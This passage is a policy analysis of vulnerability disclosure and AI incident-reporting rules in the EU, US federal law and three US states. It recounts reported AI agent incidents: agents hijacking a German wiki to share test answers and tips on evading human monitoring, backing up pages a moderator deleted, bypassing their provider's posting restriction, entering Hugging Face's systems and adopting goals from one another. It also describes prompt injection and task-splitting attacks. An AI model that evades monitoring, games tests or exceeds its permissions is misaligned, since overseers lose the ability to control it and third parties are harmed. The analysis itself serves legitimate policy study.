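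Intel later told Congress that it had limited early notice to companies that could help with the fixes. This was a sensible way to limit leaks, but it excluded the people whose job was to advise everyone else. CERT/CC's first notice told users to replace their processors, which was impractical for nearly all of them, and CERT/CC soon advised them to install updates instead. Several smaller cloud companies formed a group to work out what to do.

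The embargo worked fairly well for the companies inside it. It lasted seven months, and nobody has reported attacks from that period. The decision to leave out CERT/CC is harder to defend. If 50 companies already know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, telling one more such party raises the total risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

### When attackers already know

Secrecy helps much less once an attack has begun. Log4j is a free component that many programs use to keep a log of events. In 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular kind of text. On 24 November the engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Details of the flaw, now known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fix the next day. That fix was incomplete, so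 Apache had to release more over the following days.

The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks from 1 December. By then, keeping the vulnerability secret mostly helped the attackers. With a warning, defenders could have switched off the vulnerable feature or disconnected important machines without waiting for a patch. But nobody seems to have recognised the attacks until Cloudflare and others searched their old records, so even a rule requiring immediate warning of any known attack would have done little in that first week.

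A failure already spreading between agents is more like Log4Shell than Spectre, because the people exposed to it can often cut a connection before anyone has explained the cause.

### From custom to legal duty

For most of CERT/CC's history, reporting a vulnerability was voluntary. In the European Union, some reporting became compulsory on 11 September 2026, when Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Manufacturers of connected hardware and software must now report a vulnerability in their product if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents, including, according to the law firm Freshfields, those that could lead to malicious code running on a user's system.

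The reports come in stages:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | That the problem exists, and the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The general nature of the problem, and measures that the manufacturer or users can take |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Full description, severity, impact and remedy |
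| Final report on an incident | One month after the 72-hour notification | Full description, severity, impact and remedy |

The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu notes that the deadlines for the two final reports start from different events. One report is due within 14 days after a remedy is available, so its deadline never arrives if the manufacturer never produces a remedy. The short deadlines for the earlier reports make this less serious, because the authorities already know that the flaw exists.

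Manufacturers file reports through the Single Reporting Platform (SRP), run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each submission goes simultaneously to ENISA and the responsible national response team, which must forward it without delay to its counterparts in every other country where the product is available. The team can delay forwarding only in exceptional cases and on cybersecurity grounds, which the European Commission defined further in December 2025. The manufacturer must also warn affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

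Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, puts a similar duty on organisations that operate important services, such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. If the incident affects other member states, the national authorities must inform them and ENISA. One attack can therefore produce a report from the maker of the vulnerable product and another from the hospital that was using it. The directive depends on national laws, and in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for passing them, the Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not finished.

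In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 covers incidents rather than vulnerabilities. Organisations in sectors such as energy and health care would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The duty begins only when a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Companies complained that it was too broad, and CISA moved its target date for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

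CIRCIA gives organisations that report incidents unusually strong protection. Regulators may not punish an organisation using information they obtained solely from its report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. The organisation can still face penalties for the underlying failure if the evidence comes from another source.

China's rule has the lowest reporting threshold. Since September 2021, makers of network products must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, even if no one has exploited it and no patch exists. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell.

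### The danger of collecting unpatched flaws

A government office that receives early reports accumulates a stock of unfixed flaws, which hackers might steal and the government's own intelligence services might want to use. More than 50 security experts made this argument in an October 2023 open letter about the draft Cyber Resilience Act. They wanted manufacturers to report only after a remedy was available and asked for a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but let national teams delay passing on sensitive reports.

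The objection is stronger the more a government learns that attackers don't already know. The EU duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker has already used, and the early warning doesn't have to explain how the attack works. Other attackers could still learn from a leak, and each additional office that receives a report makes a leak more likely. China's ministry, by contrast, also receives reports of flaws that attackers may not have found.

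There is some evidence that China's government uses these reports for hacking. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' increased use of previously unknown flaws. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry shared reports with bodies connected to China's main intelligence service. No one has publicly traced a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack, but an intelligence service would be unlikely to disclose such a link.

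The objection partly applies to agents. A notice that a certain agent is sending false booking data contains little that would help an attacker. Instructions for making the agent send false data would help one, but a recipient trying to limit the damage seldom needs them on the first day.

### More flaws than people can fix

In 2026, AI tools began finding vulnerabilities faster than people could process them. The year's total of new CVE records passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also gives a different count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Earlier in the year, the security analyst Jerry Gamblin had forecast about 70,000 for all of 2026, according to *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most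 of the surge to AI.

Gamblin argued at the July forum against treating the surge as a catastrophe, because a CVE record only identifies a flaw and few flaws need urgent action. VulnCheck's figures partly support this, since the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. But at that rate, an increase from 48,150 flaws to 100,000 would still roughly double the number exploited, from about 670 to 1,400.

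Forum participants described sorting reports as the main bottleneck. Some were receiving ten times as many as before. Many reports were duplicates or wrong, and polished writing was no longer a sign that the sender had checked anything. Several participants mentioned burnout. Others reported that AI also helped with the response. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of AI-written fixes needed no changes from a human reviewer. A bank with its own engineers can deploy such fixes quickly, whereas much open-source software depends on a few volunteers.

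The best public record of the gap between finding and fixing software flaws comes from Anthropic. Its Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to look for flaws in important software, and a public ledger lists those in open-source projects. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger in early November listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers.

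Those were only the flaws that had been reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger, including 1,654 duplicates. A month earlier, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. Human review matters, since the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities.

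The ledger makes the result look somewhat worse than it was. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. By 30 November, Anthropic's count of fixes had risen to 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The number of reported flaws had barely changed, so either the maintainers had caught up quickly or Anthropic had updated old entries. Even so, about seven out of eight reported flaws had no confirmed fix.

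The CVE Program has responded by moving some of the sorting to the AI companies that cause the surge. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets them assign CVE numbers themselves for a six-month trial. A person must validate each finding, and the company must check for duplicates and offer a fix where feasible. If the vendor has no numbering authority of its own, the AI company must contact the vendor and wait 72 hours before assigning a number, so that the vendor can choose a different authority.

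### Shorter embargoes

An embargo protects users only as long as nobody else finds the flaw. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of finding it each month. Over a three-month embargo, the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month risk rises to about 66%, compared with 30% for a one-month embargo.

Google and Anthropic both cited faster rediscovery when they shortened their deadlines in November 2026.

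| Finder | Earlier deadline for vendors | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days, plus up to 30 for users to install the patch | 90 days in total; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from 1 January 2027 |

Google dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. According to Silvanovich, vendors worry that if Google publishes before a patch is ready, every attacker will learn of the flaw at once. They also worry that the deadline might lead some vendors to fix Google's reports before more serious ones, or to stop trying if they decide they can't meet it. These are good reasons to lower the limit in steps, but they don't make the older limit safe.

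Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) keeps a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using and allows more time for critical infrastructure. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Coordinators such as CERT/CC can therefore expect more cases and less time for each.

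### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and agreed with it on what to publish and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

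An ordinary embargo would be difficult here. The flaws are in the mathematics, so no single vendor can patch them, and anyone who uses the algorithms could be affected. But newer standards already exist, so the companies can advise everyone to switch to them without revealing what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

But the secrecy also prevents organisations from knowing which of their systems to replace first. Bitcoin's signatures, for example, rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies did not say whether it is affected, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Official warnings added to the confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat, while in a joint notice with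 two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies and the government then coordinated their statements to calm the public, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

Intel had told the US government about Spectre and Meltdown too late. This time the government knew first, which revives the argument about stockpiling vulnerabilities, since the NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of the internet's weak points is coming to be held privately by two companies and the officials they consult. The companies have given no date for publishing the details. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may well find them too, which is the best reason to treat the secrecy as temporary.

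### Why model behaviour fits badly into CVE records

A CVE record works best for a distinct, fixable flaw in a product. Prompt injection is harder to describe that way. An attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. CWE, a companion catalogue of weakness types, has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024, according to CIRCL (2024), but that doesn't mean every successful attack should get its own CVE number.

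Some AI flaws do get a CVE number. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an email. Microsoft could fix it by changing the application around the model. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the program's AI working group thinks most such problems arise in applications rather than in models.

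NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* supports this view by comparing models to databases. If a website lets strangers send commands to its database, the fault lies with the website, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA argues that a CVE number for a model would usually just restate that all models are susceptible to a known kind of attack. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone deliberately corrupted through its training data, because users can identify that model and stop using it.

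The comparison is weaker for an agent built to read strangers' messages and act on them, because restricting its inputs may defeat its purpose. Deployers of a shared model could also use a common reference for a dangerous behaviour in one version, even if the provider can only make that behaviour rarer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or make the system perform worse.

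The CVE Program advises against treating the ability to get past an inherently imperfect defence as a vulnerability, and this advice covers many ways of talking a model out of its restrictions. OpenAI (2025) leaves such "jailbreaks" and other model behaviour out of its CVE policy and generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. That is reasonable for flaws that customers can't patch, but a company whose agents interacted with the faulty service may find no public record of the problem.

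The July intrusion involved both kinds of problem. OpenAI could report the Artifactory flaw to JFrog through the usual channels. But JFrog and Hugging Face could not patch the agents' readiness to adopt goals from one another, because it was not a flaw in their products. It also had no CVE number that other companies could look up.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a disclosure process for AI flaws that go beyond security vulnerabilities. A newer reporting system, FLARE-AI, now passes reports to CERT/CC's online coordination platform. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if warranted, contact the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. One report can reach several AI providers, but CERT/CC cannot compel them to respond.

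## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Unlike CERT/CC, which can't make an AI provider answer a report, the European Union can fine providers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which many agents run on. Only the Article 55 duty has much practical force today.

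### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an event involving an AI system, including a malfunction, is a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly" causes one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
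- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The duty does not cover near misses. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and usually no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first.

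A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. These rules help when a deployer sees the harm first, but the only provider it has to contact is that of its own system, even if another company's agent sent it a false message.

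The provider must also preserve evidence, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files as examples. A provider rushing to stop a spreading failure would therefore have to notify the authorities before making some fixes, but wouldn't have to wait for a reply.

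Few of the agent failures described so far would have to be reported. The hotel's booking agent and the manufacturer's forecasting agent are not high-risk systems, and the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for finance. The power-grid agent is probably high-risk, but a blackout that engineers can repair in a day is not irreversible, so it would be reportable only if it caused one of the other harms, such as a death. The draft guidance also exempts critical infrastructure from most of Article 73 because other laws, such as the NIS2 Directive, already require reports there. For those systems, providers would have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

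### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the rules that define high-risk systems apply, Article 73 covers almost no systems.

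The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September 2025. It invited comments until 7 November, according to its web page *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In May 2026 that page still offered only the draft, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version since. Several paragraphs of the draft end in empty placeholders.

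Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

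Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of control.

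The Act sets no fixed deadline for model providers to report serious incidents, and it defines such incidents only for AI systems, not for models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills in these details. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that hasn't signed it must still report under the Act, without a fixed deadline.

| Harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
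|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" affecting several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

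The Code's deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, so they do little to speed up reporting by a company that is slow to understand an incident. In the Hugging Face case, a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, 12 days after the intrusion ended.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. The Code asks providers for the chain of events that led to the harm, the model involved, a root-cause analysis and any related patterns, including near misses. Those facts would help an investigator trace how a failure spread. But a near miss goes into a report only if a serious incident has prompted that report.

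### One system, one occurrence, one cause

In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticised the draft guidance for Article 73 in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They argue that the draft assumes each harm involves one AI system, happens once and has a single cause. They also object that outsiders such as users, researchers and civil society groups have no structured way to report incidents.

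The Act is more flexible than this suggests, because its phrase "directly or indirectly" covers harm at the end of a chain. The draft counts an incident as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Under that test, one agent's false message can be a cause even if three other companies' agents passed it on. The draft also lists "ripple effects" among the factors that make damage to property serious.

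In every example of indirect harm in the draft, a person or an organisation acts on the output of one AI system, such as a doctor who trusts a wrong scan analysis. The draft also excludes harm due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If another company's agent counts as a user, a provider could argue that harm caused by a false message from that agent was due to user error and need not be reported.

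Interaction failures fit the causal test less well. Suppose three petrol stations use pricing software and any two of the programs are enough to push prices up. Removing any one program would not lower prices, so none of the three is a cause under the draft's test, even though together they raised prices. The Commission could fix this with a sentence or two. A footnote in its draft already quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems".

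Higher petrol prices would still not be reportable, because they are not among the harms listed in Article 3(49). Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover cumulative and non-physical harms, such as the gradual spread of propaganda through chatbots. They also call the guidance legally binding, whereas Article 73 describes it as guidance "to facilitate compliance". Guidance can interpret the list in Article 3(49), but only legislators can add to it.

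Another example is a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to Anthropic's model Claude one by one. The attack is a good example of harm that no single step reveals, but it involved a general-purpose model and so falls under Article 55, which the draft expressly leaves aside.

The Commission has a reasonable case for a narrow definition. Its draft says authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action. The draft's examples of ordinary incidents include misclassifications and temporary downtime. If 10,000 deployers each had to report one such incident a week, authorities would receive 520,000 reports a year and could easily miss the few that mattered. Vulnerability coordinators already have this problem with AI-written reports.

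That argument supports a high threshold for harm, but not a rule that a single system must cause it. The Commission could keep the current threshold and clarify that harm caused by a chain of agents, or by several agents responding to one another, can meet it.

Outsiders have only limited ways to report incidents. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, and the Commission has launched a whistleblower tool (Fortune, 2026). But a person who sees an agent behaving strangely may have no evidence of a breach and no inside knowledge of the company.

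### The hijacked German wiki

On 24 May 2026, AI agents started posting lists of links on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. According to Willison, a human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed the posts as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed the moderator deleting pages, they started making backup copies. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

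The agents were OpenAI's and were using the wiki to share test answers and advice on avoiding human monitoring. Nolan reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. But the moderator was neither the agents' provider nor their deployer, so the Act gave the moderator no role in reporting.

The public found out on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator first noticed, when Reuters reported the findings of the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers later found more sites where agents had gathered. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and classed it as misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways people did not intend. The company added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

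It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Nolan and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to be about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion and not the wiki incident. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Regnier does not specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the Hugging Face intrusion.

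Regnier also refused to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay. According to Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, Regnier warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe the planned measures precisely.

Euractiv's article was mainly about another case, in which OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. Independent researchers revealed this in September. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

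| Incident | Who detected it outside OpenAI | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face | Yes, according to Euractiv |
| German wiki | A moderator saw spam; the Nightingale Collective linked it to OpenAI's agents | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Independent researchers | No formal report, the Commission confirmed |

Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. On the wording of the law, OpenAI has a decent argument that it didn't have to report the wiki:

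| Kind of harm | Does the wiki incident qualify? |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | No, it was a little-used hobby site |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | No evidence of one |
| Serious harm to property | Doubtful, since a moderator can delete the edits |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | Doubtful, since anyone may edit the wiki |

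The closest question is whether the takeover caused serious damage to property. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classes the takeover as harm to property, but an AI system generated that label and the entry gives the wrong year. The Commission's draft has the most detailed test of serious damage, although it is written for high-risk systems. Under that test, the damage must prevent people from using the property for its intended purpose, and whether it is permanent also matters. A wiki full of unwanted posts might be unusable for a week, but its owners can restore it.

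Whether this was a breach depends on which restriction the agents bypassed. OpenAI had allowed them to read the wiki but not to post on it, so they bypassed OpenAI's own restriction. Nobody has shown that they stole data or broke into the wiki's server.

The incident was probably not reportable, but it was an early sign of the behaviour that led to the July intrusion. The Nightingale researchers think OpenAI found out around 22 June, because visitors linked to the company appeared on the wiki shortly before the agents stopped. If they are right, and a 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 7 July, four days before its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The AI Office could not yet enforce the Act, so a report might have changed nothing, but it would have warned someone outside the company.

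### Models that never reach the market

Article 55 applies to providers of models on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before release. An unreleased model, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, may therefore cause harm in Europe without triggering any duty to report it.

The Commission rejects that conclusion. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. An unnamed official told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports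 the official's comments, along with a comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

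Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the text, since a model that breaks out of a test has not been offered to anyone. But an affected company suffers the same damage whether or not the model has been offered, so the Commission's reading is closer to the purpose of the law. The lifecycle argument is strongest for a model that a provider later sells and weakest for one that it keeps for internal research.

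The Hugging Face case may not settle whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, so the AI Office can rely on its involvement without arguing about the unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the unreleased model had been the only one involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the intrusion. This gap matters because companies test their most capable models internally before they release them.

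The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

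### Who hears about a report

After an Article 73 report, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights. The notice to the Commission follows an older product safety regulation, whose rapid alert system also connects the member states. Other governments should therefore be able to learn of the incident, but the draft guidance doesn't explain how. Its passage on the Commission's role contains only a note about informing other authorities and an "Alert System".

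Article 55 does not require the AI Office to warn other states when it receives a report. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires the response team that receives a report to forward it to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires anyone to warn other providers or the affected party. Under Article 20, a provider that corrects or withdraws a faulty high-risk system must inform its own distributors and deployers. This would help with a common-cause failure among one provider's customers, but the notice would not reach the owner of an affected wiki or a company whose agents had read the same wiki page.

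The AI Office is still the best-placed body in the EU to connect reports from different providers, since it supervises all of them. In the Omnibus, the European Commission also proposed that the office oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models, which would give it more of the evidence. But the office can compare only the reports it receives, and its independent scientific advisers told the Commission in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, wants the office to evaluate models itself instead of relying on companies to report.

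By September, Anthropic and Google had also disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. An early, confidential warning about the wiki could have led them to check whether their own agents were leaving messages on public websites. But if the AI Office had received such a warning, the Act would not have required it to pass the warning on.

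## Critical safety incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that never reach the market. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover a developer's most powerful models whether or not it has released them. But they require developers to report very few incidents, and California's emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion did not have to be reported.

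California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

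### One definition in three laws

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Weight theft: someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
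- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

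A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

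The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy these definitions almost word for word. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, recipients and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
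| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from public-records law | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

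The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these laws for ignoring it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

Most of the agent failures described earlier would not be reportable. The forecasting agent that misread a chart neither attacked anyone nor evaded control, so it did not cause catastrophic harm in the legal sense, however much money the mistake cost. The same is true of pricing programs that push up prices while working as designed.

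The phrase "single incident" could exclude other cases. If agents built on one model stole $3 million from each of 400 companies, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold if it counted as a separate incident.

The duty to report does not cover affected parties, deployers or outside testers, such as the firm that saw several labs' models misbehave in the same faulty environment. Anyone may submit a report, but the state agencies are required to review only developers' reports.

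Less powerful models fall outside the duty too, although California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents that involve them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents as well. It cites the University of Toronto's prototype worm, which ran on a freely available model, and the hundreds of thousands of agent tools in circulation by early 2026. Under the three laws, the first report of a real worm of this kind would probably have to be voluntary.

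### The Hugging Face intrusion under each category

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but the shared definition means that the analysis is the same for all three states.

| Category | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | No reported death or injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm | Agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, but caused nothing close to the required deaths or damage | No |
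| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody | No |
| Deception | Agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and disguised some of their actions | Unclear |

Deception is the only category that does not require anyone to suffer harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find each of the category's conditions open to doubt.

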